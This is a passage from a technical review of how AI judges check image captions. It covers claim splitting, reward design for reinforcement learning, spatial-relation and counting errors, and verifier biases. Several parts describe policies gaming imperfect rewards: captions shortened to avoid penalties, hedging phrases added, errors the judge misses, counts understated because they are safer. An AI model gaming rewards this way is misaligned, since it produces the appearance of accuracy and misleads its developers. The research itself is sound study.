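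Suppose the correct Response A is the reference for Response B. The two differ on who is on the left, who holds the umbrella and how many bicycles there are. All three of B's statements are false, so both rewards are 0. Comparing the responses catches the errors that the loose split misses.

Oddly, though, dividing by *D* means that harmless differences can raise the actor-only reward even when the mistake stays the same. If the fourth bicycle were B's only mistake, *D* would be 1 and both rewards would still be 0. Adding four harmless differences would raise the actor-only reward to 0.8.

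The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with GRPO on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions for each. For the holistic rewards, the judge scored each caption from 0 to 10, with or without the reference. Its instructions mentioned both coverage and accuracy. The first three columns of results come from Capability, a captioning benchmark, and the last is an average over five visual question-answering benchmarks.

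| Reward | All caption categories | Object numbers | Spatial relations | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Holistic, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Holistic, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| Itemised, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Itemised, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 63.5 |

The holistic rewards quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more facts. This happened even though the judge had instructions to consider coverage, and the problem was worse without a reference. A single score doesn't show whether a caption improved by getting details right or by dropping them.

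Itemising alone did not produce a large gain. The actor-only version left the model's captioning ability roughly unchanged and did slightly worse on visual questions than the holistic reward with a reference. Most of the improvement came with the relative version, which also gives the model credit when the reference is wrong.

Itemised errors let a developer choose the balance between hallucinations and missing facts. With the relative reward and equal weights for all severities, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With severity weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, they averaged 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts.

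Models can also avoid errors by hedging. The judge treats "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows red, and a separate rule lowers the reward for captions that hedge too often:

*R* ← *R* × exp(−0.1 × max(0, *n<sub>hedges</sub>* − *n<sub>free</sub>*))

A caption can contain one hedging phrase per 90 words without penalty. A 270-word caption with five is two over its limit and keeps 82% of its reward. Without the rule, hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words. The list of phrases includes "about" and "around", so the "around" in a sensible statement like "The clock reads around 11:20" counts toward the limit.

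Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced both the training rewards and the counts of hallucinations and missing facts. A model trained on these rewards may learn to make errors that Gemini misses, and the counts would then miss them too. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's verdicts and found 87% correct. The Capability results are separate from these counts.

The researchers also found that Gemini reported more hallucinations when it compared captions with human-written descriptions (1.52 per caption) than when it split the same captions into atomic claims and had no description (0.97). Some of the extra detections may be false alarms. But Gemini and GPT-5.2 also agreed more closely about hallucinations when they had the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.38, so at least some are probably real. With a list of claims, the judge knows what to check, but a second description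 also gives it an idea of what the right answer might be.

### Facts judged alone and facts judged together

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* receives all the differences at once, while RLAIF-V's verifier receives one claim at a time. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested whether this matters. It used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, without further training, to classify whether an image supports a short statement, contradicts it or does neither. A larger language model split the statements into facts.

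The best result with whole statements was 75.4% accuracy on 17,901 test cases. Showing the model the facts together, as parts of one statement, gave 75.7%, and letting it split the statement itself gave 76.5%. Judging each fact alone was about one percentage point less accurate than judging the whole statement. It corrected 468 of the whole-statement method's errors but introduced 644 new ones.

Bad splits are unlikely to have caused the loss of accuracy, because the method that showed the facts together used the same splits and lost none. Vethiappan and colleagues point to missing context and the rule for combining verdicts. A statement counted as supported only if every fact was supported, and as contradicted if any fact was contradicted, so a single wrong verdict could change the result.

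RLAIF-V's count is less sensitive to a single wrong verdict, which changes the score by one point and often leaves the order of two responses unchanged. The loss from the combining rule therefore doesn't apply directly to ranking, but the loss of context does, because RLAIF-V also verifies each claim without the rest of the response.

The statements were also much shorter than image descriptions. Almost two thirds contained only one fact, so there was nothing to split. This probably makes both the gains and the losses look small.

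Judgments of whole statements and judgments of separate claims often failed on different cases, so combining them could help. A small classifier trained on labelled examples to weigh twelve predictions from the two models reached 80.3%. A simple majority vote reached only 76.9%, so the benefit depends on learning when to trust each prediction.

### Mixed results in text fact-checking

Researchers who check written claims against documents have studied this question for longer, with equally mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a test in which each claim was split into two to four facts and counted as supported only if every fact was supported. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, helped some specialised checkers and hurt others, and multiplied the cost by two to four. The researchers advised against splitting until it shows a clear benefit.

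Splitting claims helped in *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims. The gain was largest for claims with conflicting evidence, probably because a claim can contain a correct figure and a wrong comparison, and separate questions prompt the checker to look at both.

The evidence also has to match the smaller claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised F1 by 0.06 on a dataset of rumours when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Splitting made almost no difference when the original claim's evidence was repeated for each smaller claim, and on another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. RLAIF-V also repeats the evidence, giving the verifier the whole image for every claim. The comparison is imperfect because the image contains the evidence for all its details, but a verifier may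 still find one bicycle in a crowded street more easily in a crop of the right area.

The better method also depends on what is being measured. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares ways of judging answers against a reference, using recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. When a good answer had to be complete, splitting the answer was less accurate than judging it whole, for every judge and on both datasets. On one of those datasets, splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the answer whole. When the task was to spot common misconceptions, splitting the answer was competitive with judging it whole, and significantly better with two of the judges.

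This pattern fits the results for captions. RLAIF-V's score, which ignores omissions, is better at picking the less hallucinated of two similar responses than at predicting how people will rate a caption.

There may be no general rule about whether checking claims separately works better than judging the whole response. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed and reports finding no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

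### Would splitting still win with a 2026 verifier?

The results probably differ largely because some verifiers are stronger than others. In RLAIF-V's test, the open model's judgments of whole responses seem to have carried almost no information, so almost any usable signal would have beaten them. GPT-4V's ratings of whole responses were far better, and splitting short written claims did not help GPT-4. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier text studies found that the benefit of splitting varies with the verifier's strength and the length of the input.

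A stronger verifier improves claim-by-claim checking too. In the earlier example of two responses with 12 claims each, 82.5% of the pairs that formed were ordered correctly. If the verifier instead catches 95% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, the share rises to 99.6%, assuming independent verdicts. A holistic judge would have to order almost every pair correctly to compete, unless the verifier's mistakes are systematic.

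Splitting a response into claims is more likely to help when the response is long. The clearest results against splitting come from single sentences, while a detailed image description can contain dozens of claims. Removing decomposition lowered the hallucination detector OmniHallu's score on image descriptions by 7.9 points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The type of claim can matter more than length, because splitting can lose the link between an object and its attributes or relations, and a claim that an object exists contains no such link.

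Splitting should therefore add less now than the 30-point lead from 2024 suggests, because a current model can detect that a paragraph contains an error. The results from *ClaimDiff-RL* still support listing individual points for long captions, even with a strong judge. The case for checking every claim in isolation is weaker, and the best recent evidence is against it for short statements.

A direct test would have one current verifier check the same long responses as whole texts, as lists of claims with one call per response, and as separate claims with one call each. It would also need more pairs than the original test seems to have used. Reliably distinguishing 90% agreement from 95% takes about 430 pairs per method if each method has its own sample.

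## Relational and spatial claims

A false claim about how objects relate, such as who holds the umbrella, can escape at two points. The splitter may drop the relation, so the verifier never judges it, or the splitter may keep it and the verifier may accept it anyway. For any one relational error:

chance of losing a point = chance that the split keeps the relation × chance that the verifier rejects the false claim

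If the splitter keeps 80% of relations and the verifier rejects a third of the false ones, the response loses a point for about 27% of its relational errors. Perfect splitting would raise this only to 33%, while a verifier that rejected 78% of false relations would raise it to 62% with the same splitter. Both rejection rates are close to what open models achieve on photographs.

### How splitting loses a relation

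The loose split of Response B contains the claim "One man stands to the left of another", which is true of almost any two men side by side. The claim omits which man the response placed on the left.

The response claimed that the same man wears a grey coat and stands to the left of another man. The loose claims are separate "there is" statements: there is a man in a grey coat, and there is a man who stands to the left of another. Both can be true when no one man fits both descriptions, so every loose claim can pass although the response is wrong. If one man does fit both, both statements are true, so losing the binding can make the check more lenient but never stricter.

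Relations among three or more objects are harder to split. A splitter can infer from "A dog sits between the two men" that one man is on the dog's left and the other on its right, but not which man is on which side. If it writes a left/right claim for each man, it has to guess, and a wrong guess turns a true sentence into two false claims. If it instead writes "The dog is next to the man in the grey coat" and "The dog is next to the man in the red jacket", these may both be true even when the dog is sitting to one side of the pair. "The tallest of the three" doesn't imply "He is tall", and it can be split into comparisons only if the splitter knows who else is in the group.

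Actions with roles have the same problem. "The waiter hands the guest a cup" involves two people and an object, but FaithScore and FGAIF allow only two entities in a relation. A splitter that follows their rule might produce three claims: the waiter touches a cup, the guest touches a cup, and the waiter faces the guest. All three would still be true if the guest were handing the cup to the waiter.

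The remedy is to keep the relation and both identifying descriptions in one claim, such as "The man in the grey coat stands to the left of the man in the red jacket." But a "no" could then be about the coat, the jacket or the order, so a response that gets the coat's colour wrong may lose a second point for a relation it got right. And if no description singles out one object, even careful splitting can't give the question a definite answer.

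### Why left, front and near are hard to judge

To answer "Is X to the left of Y?", a verifier has to find both objects and keep track of their roles. X is the target, the object being located, and Y is the reference, the object it is located relative to. Swapping the roles reverses the answer. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested ten vision-language models with such swaps. On What'sUp, a set of photographs of objects in controlled positions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both the original and the swapped question correctly in only 81.0% of cases.

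If LLaVA-1.6-Mistral were equally accurate on the reversed questions and its errors were independent, it would get both right 79% of the time. If it instead worked out the layout once and used it for both answers, it would get both right close to 89% of the time. Its actual rate is much nearer 79%, so it seems to answer the two questions almost independently.

Position information usually reaches the model. An image encoder attaches a position code to each patch, and in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored this code without moving any pixels. Three models then gave the same answer as they did for an actual mirrored photograph on 84% to 93% of left/right questions. Altering the code in other ways also changed many answers, so the mirroring result partly reflects disruption. In most of their remaining errors, the models gave the same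 relation whichever object was the target, which suggests that they had trouble finding the objects or linking the objects' positions to their roles.

Even when a verifier has found both objects, checking a claim about left or right requires knowing whose point of view the claim uses. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives the example of a bag that is to the left of a man from the camera's position but to his right from his own. In the invented photograph, suppose both men face the camera. "The man in the grey coat stands to the left of the man in the red jacket" is then false from the viewer's point of view but true from the men's.

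Descriptions often do not state the point of view, and *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) reports that models then give inconsistent answers. The *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) describes a model that interprets directions from the camera's point of view by default, while people often use the object's own orientation. Chairs are especially confusing because people take a chair's right side to be the right-hand side of someone sitting in it. A splitter can reduce the ambiguity by writing "on the left side of the picture", but only when that meaning is clear from the response.

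"In front of" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean nearer the camera or on the side an object faces. It also requires judging distance from a flat picture. One cue is that things higher in an image tend to be farther away. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers agreed with this cue on 84.9% of depth questions, as often as the correct answers did. But the model could only partly identify the exceptions, such as a lamp that hangs close to the camera.

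"Near" and "far" have no fixed boundary. A bicycle two metres from a wall may be near it compared with a bicycle across the street, but not compared with bicycles leaning against the wall. *RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) leaves near/far out of its method for testing a claim against its opposite, because whether "near" and "far" exclude each other depends on scale and context.

Models also rely on what scenes usually look like. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) points out that a model that has seen many captions of men riding horses may report riding when a man is only standing beside a horse. When Cui and colleagues turned What'sUp photographs upside down, three models kept 28% to 50% of their answers about what was on or under what. After a left/right flip, they kept at most 4% of their answers about left and right. Some of the unchanged answers may be reasonable,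 because a cup still rests on its table in an upside-down photograph, but the difference is also consistent with the models relying on where cups usually are.

### Accuracy on different relations

Patil and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kamath, Hessel and Chang, which introduced What'sUp and found accuracy 20 to 30 points lower on spatial questions than on questions about objects. That gap describes an earlier generation of models. In Cui and colleagues' tests, newer models did well when they had to choose between relations:

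| Model | CV-Bench: left/right | CV-Bench: above/below | What'sUp: left/right | What'sUp: on/under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73.1% | 74.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.1% | 89.5% | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3 2B | 72.1% | 78.3% | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 93.2% | 89.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93.2% | – | 99.0% | – |

Left and right can still be hard for larger models in more complex scenes. On the test set of *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was correct on 76% of "left of" examples and 83% of "right of" examples, with more than 300 examples of each. It reached 93% on "in front of", perhaps because a model can more easily guess that relation from the objects involved. Its perfect scores on "behind" and "next to" mean little because the test set had only three and eight examples of them, respectively.

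Choosing between "left" and "right" is easier than answering the yes/no questions RLAIF-V uses. A model with a yes-bias must pick one option in a choice question, but it can accept both "left" and "right" when asked about each separately. According to *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), instruction-tuned models that generate text rarely changed their verdict when "left" was replaced with "right" in the claim.

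Liu and colleagues tested yes/no verdicts directly. Their models accepted a claim when "yes" was at least as probable as "no", which is essentially RLAIF-V's rule. The claims covered left and right, vertical position and depth in both sets of images. In VSR, a set of everyday photographs, they also covered containment. The rates below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Verifier | Images | False relations rejected | True relations rejected | Difference, in points |
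|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | VSR | 78.2% | 19.1% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | What'sUp | 72.6% | 4.4% | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | VSR | 13.7% | 2.1% | 11.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | What'sUp | 21.6% | 0.6% | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VSR | 32.8% | 10.2% | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | What'sUp | 31.2% | 3.7% | 27.5 |

InternVL3.5 is a recent model of the same size as Qwen3-VL, but it accepts most false relations, so a verifier's age and size are poor predictors of how well it judges relations. It did worst on depth. Even after Liu and colleagues removed the least certain fifth of its verdicts on What'sUp depth claims, it accepted 99.3% of the remaining false claims, compared with 16.5% for Qwen3-VL.

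Questions about actions are no easier for older models. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) reports accuracies of 50% to 53% for four open 7B models on real photographs from MMRel, a benchmark of yes/no questions about relations. The paper's method raised LLaVA-1.5 7B from 50.3% to 54.6%. Accuracy is higher on R-Bench, another relation benchmark, where *When Relations Break* (2026) reports 65% to 81% for five open models. DeepSeek-Janus 7B scored lowest, with exactly 64.66% both on upright images and on images rotated 90 degrees in either direction, which would happen if the model gave the same answer to every question.

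### OmniHallu's comparison of error types

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares relation errors with other kinds of error across images, video and audio. Its benchmark has 10,000 samples with labels for individual claims. About 60% of the samples test text written about images, video or sound, and 40% test media generated from text. The paper divides hallucinations into four types: objects (35%), attributes (25%), events (25%) and relations (15%). Event errors include invented actions and wrong sequences, and relation errors may be spatial, temporal or causal.

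Three annotators reviewed each sample, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed. This rule removed about 24% of the samples. It made the labels more reliable, but it probably also removed many relational claims whose truth depends on the point of view.

The detector uses GPT-4.1 to split the text. For images, a separate object detector checks whether objects exist, while three vision-language models vote on attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then weighs the votes and evidence. On image descriptions, the system reached a macro-F1 of 82.95, compared with 78.88 for the best earlier method.

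Objects were easiest to verify in all three media, followed by attributes, events and relations. Yang and colleagues explain this order by the number of things a verifier has to combine. For images, the tools may also contribute, because they include a dedicated detector for objects but not for relations. The improvement over earlier methods was largest for relations, at 9.2 points on average, which the researchers credit to the experts detecting different evidence. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a mistake all the experts share. Interpreting "left" from the camera's viewpoint would be one if they all did it.

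### Asking about the converse or the opposite

"The man in the grey coat is to the left of the man in the red jacket" must have the same truth value as its converse, "The man in the red jacket is to the right of the man in the grey coat". Its opposite, "The man in the grey coat is to the right of the man in the red jacket", can't also be true from the same point of view. In a yes/no check, the converse is the weaker test because a verifier that always answers "yes" would pass it.

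Wu, Liu and He (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Spatial Relations through Constraint-Aware Prompting*, prompt the model to write out how B relates to A, then the converse, how A relates to B, before it answers yes or no. A second version of the prompt has the model relate A and B to a third object first. They tested GPT-4o on 1,800 questions from three datasets, half with the answer "yes". The share of false relations rejected is calculated from their accuracy and recall.

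| Prompt | Accuracy | True relations accepted | False relations rejected | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes/no question | 66.4% | 83.2% | 49.5% | $0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in a set format | 71.0% | 84.7% | 57.3% | $0.38 |
| Converse relation first | 77.8% | 91.1% | 64.4% | $0.56 |
| Third object first | 75.6% | 79.2% | 72.1% | $0.63 |
| Both | 80.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% | $0.77 |

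The gain from analysing the converse doesn't seem to come from checking one answer against another. Analysing the converse alone gave 77.9%, about the same as analysing it before the direct relation. Analysing the direct relation first and then the converse gave 75.7%, hardly better than the 75.4% for the direct relation alone. Wu and colleagues suspect that once the model writes a false relation, it tends to derive the next one from it. A pipeline meant to check consistency should therefore ask the two questions in separate calls.

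The prompts did not solve the point-of-view problem. In one failure, GPT-4o put a building on the wrong side of a horse because it could not identify the horse's left and right. In another, it correctly placed both a cabinet and a wall to the left of a refrigerator, but this did not show where the cabinet and wall were relative to each other. Small open models sometimes did not follow the instructions at all.

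Liu and colleagues later adapted the combined prompt to Qwen3-VL 8B, but adopting the new answers would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points on VSR and 8 points on What'sUp. The prompt changed 19.9% of the model's answers on VSR, and only 32.3% of those changes corrected a mistake. On What'sUp, it changed 12.7% of the answers, and 18.3% of those changes were corrections. Their version returned only "yes" or "no", without writing out the relations, which may partly explain the poor results. Removing the instruction to think step by step had already lowered the combined method's accuracy with GPT-4o from 80.0% to 73.7%.

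Liu and colleagues' method, RECAP, mainly compares how strongly the model answers "yes" to an accepted claim and to its opposite, so a constant bias towards "yes" cancels out. They measured how often a wrongly accepted claim ranked as riskier than another verdict, with 50% expected by chance. For LLaVA-1.5's left/right verdicts on What'sUp, the figure was 55.5% using the model's ordinary confidence and 97.1% using RECAP. LLaVA-1.5 accepted most false claims, but its probabilities contained enough information to identify nearly all of these errors.

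Comparing Qwen3-VL's answers about a claim and its opposite was less reliable for depth than for left and right. One test kept about four fifths of the model's verdicts on What'sUp and measured the share of false claims among them that it had accepted. Selecting verdicts by this comparison instead of by confidence lowered that share from 21.5% to 10.4% for left/right claims but raised it from 16.5% to 27.3% for depth claims. Liu and colleagues explain that viewpoint, hidden surfaces and scale can weaken both answers. A pipeline could use the comparison for left/right claims and confidence for depth, but the better choice varies by model, since the comparison helped InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 on depth.

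RECAP only decides which verdicts to withhold. Liu and colleagues also used the same probabilities to choose among four relations for each photograph, which raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 85.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 93.7% to 95.7%, but barely changed LLaVA-1.5's. A ranking pipeline could similarly compare a claim with its opposite and reject the claim when the opposite has stronger support.

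### Measuring positions from boxes

RelCheck relies less on the vision-language model's judgment. An object detector, GroundingDINO, draws a box around each object it finds. A fixed rule then places one object to the left of another if the centre of its box is farther left by more than 8% of the image's width. A separate model, RelTR, suggests relations such as "holding" or "wearing", and GPT-5.4 uses all this evidence to correct the original response.

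Patil and colleagues tested the system on LLaVA v1 13B, a model from 2023. The position part of the MME benchmark has 30 images, each with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no".

| System | Questions right | Images with both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1 13B | 30 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| With corrections based on objects and attributes | 40 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
| With RelCheck | 45 of 60 | 18 of 30 |

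Getting seven more images fully right is a substantial gain, but the test is small. RelCheck correctly answered 13 questions that the simpler system got wrong, and missed 8 that the simpler system got right. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The evidence is better for the full benchmark, which also covers existence, counts and colours. Adding the box rule and RelTR to the same corrector significantly improved results on that benchmark (*p* = 0.025).

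In those 8 cases, the box rule gave the right relation, but the corrector failed to apply it because other evidence conflicted with it. For clear left/right claims, a pipeline could use the rule's verdict directly, but the detector would have to find objects by the splitter's full descriptions, such as "the man in the grey coat". Two boxes labelled "man" show only that one man is to the left of another, which is the same problem as with the loose split.

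The rule also can't check a relation when the detector misses one of the objects, and two-dimensional bounding boxes don't show which object is in front. It always defines left and right from the camera's point of view, so it would reject a correct description that uses "left" to mean a person's own left.

### What this does to preference pairs

As with other claims, the average penalty for each additional relational error is the difference between the rates at which the verifier rejects false and true relations. On VSR, this is 0.59 points for Qwen3-VL and 0.12 for InternVL3.5. The penalty would be zero for any verifier that rejected false relations no more often than true ones, and it is zero for every verifier if the splitter has dropped the relation.

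A verifier that catches only some relational errors can still help rank two responses if it misses the same share in each, because the response with more errors loses more points on average. If it misses them all, the preferred response is about as likely to contain a relational error as the rejected one. DPO then raises the probability of such errors in some pairs and lowers it in others, so it doesn't consistently reduce them. Even with a perfect verifier, DPO doesn't consistently reduce a mistake that both responses make, and shared mistakes are quite likely when one model writes both.

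Weak detection of relational errors also means that other errors can determine the ranking. On POPE's questions about objects, LLaVA-1.5 7B rejected 83.7% of false claims and about 10% of true ones, so an invented object would lower a response's score by 0.74 points on average. Three relational errors would lower it by 0.68 points at the model's VSR rates. With this model as the verifier, a response with three relational errors would on average rank slightly above one with a single invented object.

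Weighting relational claims by a factor of 1.5, as Hu and colleagues do, would raise the penalty for those three errors to 1.02 points. But the same factor would apply to the true relations that the verifier wrongly rejects (about one in ten for LLaVA-1.5 and one in five for Qwen3-VL on VSR). Responses that describe more relations would therefore lose more points, even when they describe them correctly.

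## Counting claims

Response B's third error is counting a fourth bicycle. "Four bicycles lean on the wall" contains the claims that there are bicycles, that they lean on the wall, and that there are four of them. The number describes the group leaning on the wall, not a single bicycle or the whole picture.

Splitting can therefore hide a wrong number even when the number is kept. Suppose the invented photograph had one more bicycle, standing at the kerb. "There are four bicycles" and "Bicycles lean on the wall" would then both be true, although only three bicycles lean on the wall. To prevent this, the splitter has to keep the number in the same claim as the description of what it counts.

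If the splitter drops the number, as in the loose split, the claims no longer contain the error. If it repeats the number, one miscount can lower the score by several points. For example, "There are four bicycles", "Four bicycles lean on the wall" and "The four bicycles stand in a row" would all be false for the same reason. Neither of the prompts that Yu and colleagues use mentions numbers, so the splitter may keep, drop or repeat them.

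### One cup described twice

A response can also imply a number without stating it. Suppose a picture shows two cups, one near the window and one on the left, by the plate. The response says, "There is one cup on the left, one by the plate and one near the window." The splitter writes a claim for each cup mentioned. All three claims are true, so the response isn't penalized for implying a third cup.

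Each claim is true if any cup fits its description. The claims don't specify that the three cups are different or give the total, which a reader infers from the repeated "one". A splitting prompt that bans added inferences, like the one in *IntroConformal*, may rule out the claim "There are three cups." Numbering the cups, as the DCScore prompt suggests, distinguishes them only if the verifier receives the whole list. The splitter could instead write a claim for each pair, such as "The cup by the plate is not the cup on the left", but *n* cups need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of these. Three cups would need three claims and ten cups would need 45, while stating the total takes only one.

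A splitter that totals objects by adding up mentions can count the same object twice. In "Three cups stand on the table. The one by the plate is chipped", it would get four cups. Captions can also spread objects of the same kind over several sentences, which is partly why *Quantity Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2024) measured counting errors with direct questions.

### Exactly three or at least three

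When a picture shows five dogs, the right answer to "Are there three dogs?" is "yes" if the question means at least three and "no" if it means exactly three.

Linguists disagree about whether the basic meaning of a number word is "at least" that number or "exactly" that number. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* describes the first view, in which "The boy caught three crabs" literally means that he caught at least three. Listeners infer that he did not catch four because the speaker would otherwise have said so. Children's judgments give some support to the second view. When all three horses have jumped over a fence, five-year-olds tend to accept "Some of the horses jumped" but reject "Two of the horses jumped".

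Number words in descriptions of photographs are more naturally read as exact. *Over-Specification of Small Cardinalities in Referential Communication* argues that speakers who recognise a small number at a glance use the number word in its exact sense. "Three dogs" in an image description almost certainly means exactly three.

Turning a claim into a question can change whether a number means "exactly" or "at least". According to *TabVer* (2024), "two goals" and "five goals" normally exclude each other in plain positive statements, but other contexts favour the "at least" reading. For example, a rule that anyone who scores two goals wins a prize also covers a player who scores five. Questions can work the same way. Someone with five chairs can truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you have three chairs?" So a claim about exactly three dogs may become a question about at least three, even though the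 converter has changed only the word order. Adding "exactly" would prevent this, but under RLAIF-V's prompt the converter must not add content.

A verifier that uses the "at least" reading penalises only numbers that are too high. It would reject Response B's four bicycles but accept a response that mentioned two. Such a verifier could miss many counting errors, because models asked to count many objects mostly give numbers that are too low. Training on its verdicts could also teach the policy model to understate counts, since a lower number is always safer.

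Developers can find out whether a verifier reads a number as "at least" or "exactly" by asking about many numbers for the same picture. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, asking whether there were *K* objects for every *K* from 0 to 100. The "yes" answers formed a continuous band, which was narrow for a few clearly visible umbrellas and wider and less stable in harder scenes. The band would run from 0 to the true number if the model consistently read *K* as "at least *K*", and would contain only the true number if it read *K* as "exactly *K*" and counted perfectly.

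### "A few" and "several"

Claims with vague quantities can't be checked against a single correct number. For *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), 203 people rated how accurately statements such as "There are a few birds in the image" described photographs with 2 to 100 objects. As the number of objects rose, the ratings gradually fell for "few" and "a few" and rose for "many" and "a lot of". The size of the objects also had a small effect. "Several" was not tested, but it presumably has no sharp limits either.

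The models in the study matched these ratings only loosely. The probabilities that two LLaVA models gave to the statements correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.54, depending on the word. InstructBLIP and Molmo hardly distinguished between the words. For most models, the patterns changed when the prompt asked for a description of the image instead of the amount.

RLAIF-V's rule still gives every claim like "a few bicycles" a firm verdict, so whether the claim loses a point may depend on how the question is worded. A pipeline could reject vague quantities only when they are plainly wrong, such as "several bicycles" when the image shows one. Models should be able to do this, since Che and colleagues found that they reliably tell tens of pigeons from millions. But under this lenient rule, "several bicycles" is less likely to be marked wrong than "three bicycles".

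### How well current models count

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on photographs and on drawings of dots. The last column below gives the highest number of dots a model reached before its accuracy fell below 80%.

| Model | Photos with 2–10 objects | Photos with 8–80 objects | Dots counted reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.2% | 11.0% | 6 |
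| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.6% | 25.0% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51.0% | 150 |

All nine models were close to perfect with up to four dots. The two open models were wrong on more than a third of the photographs with ten objects or fewer. That is close to the error rate of Google's PaLI model, which got about 40% of counting questions wrong in a 2023 test, but the two tests used different images, so the similar rates do not show a lack of progress. Some other open models count less accurately than Qwen3-VL. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) left the other open models out of one experiment because they could not reliably count fewer than ten stones on a small Go board.

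The wrong answers are usually close. On generated photorealistic images with one to ten objects, Che and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 8B gave the exact count 88.8% of the time and was off by at most one 98.9% of the time. That would be good enough for many uses, but checking a claim about a count requires the exact number, because the miscounts in responses are probably close too, such as four bicycles instead of three.

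These tests asked for a number, while RLAIF-V asks for a "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues tried both with models from 2023. Their published rates imply that LLaVA-1.5 7B accepted about 75% of correct numbers and rejected about 55% of wrong numbers near the correct one. InstructBLIP rejected only about 3% of the wrong ones. When the number in the question was LLaVA's own earlier answer, the rates imply that it rejected at most 22% of its wrong counts. If newer models behave similarly, a model that checks its own responses is likely to miss most of its miscounts.

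#### When the familiar number is wrong

Models can also give a number from memory. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* by making small changes to images of well-known things. They gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to a shoe logo, changed the number of stars on flags, and added or removed rows on game boards. They also included optical illusions and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

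The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all among the best at the time. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they were right 17.05% of the time and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. Average accuracy was about 11% without the illusions, which are not counting tasks.

A simple classifier working from the output of image encoders got 95.26% of the leg counts right, so the models had not simply failed to see the extra parts. Removing the background raised the five models' accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene helped trigger the familiar answer.

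Newer models still often give the familiar number instead of the one shown in the image. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, 14 of them open, with multiple-choice questions about 554 pairs of normal and altered images. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered images, people scored 97.5%, and the best open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1%. Letting models reason before answering added only 3.8 points on average for the four tested this way. The familiar number accounted for 77% of the errors on altered images. Models gave it more often when a part had been removed (64–67% of cases) than when one had been added (22–36%).

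In most photographs the familiar number is also the correct one, so this bias rarely causes a wrong verdict. It matters for unusual subjects such as a three-legged dog, where a response with the correct count could lose a point and one that counted four legs would not.

### Ways to check a number

The simplest alternative to a yes/no question is to ask "How many bicycles lean on the wall?" and compare the answer with the number in the response. This avoids both the "at least" reading and the verifier's bias towards answering "yes". Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their test because of that bias.

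The comparison depends on how accurately the verifier counts. If the verifier were as accurate as Qwen3-VL 8B is on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, a pipeline that required an exact match would reject about 38% of correct numbers. Allowing a difference of one would prevent most of these mistakes, but would also accept Response B's fourth bicycle. A margin makes more sense for large numbers, which the response may give only approximately. Few people would call "a hundred people" an error if there were 97.

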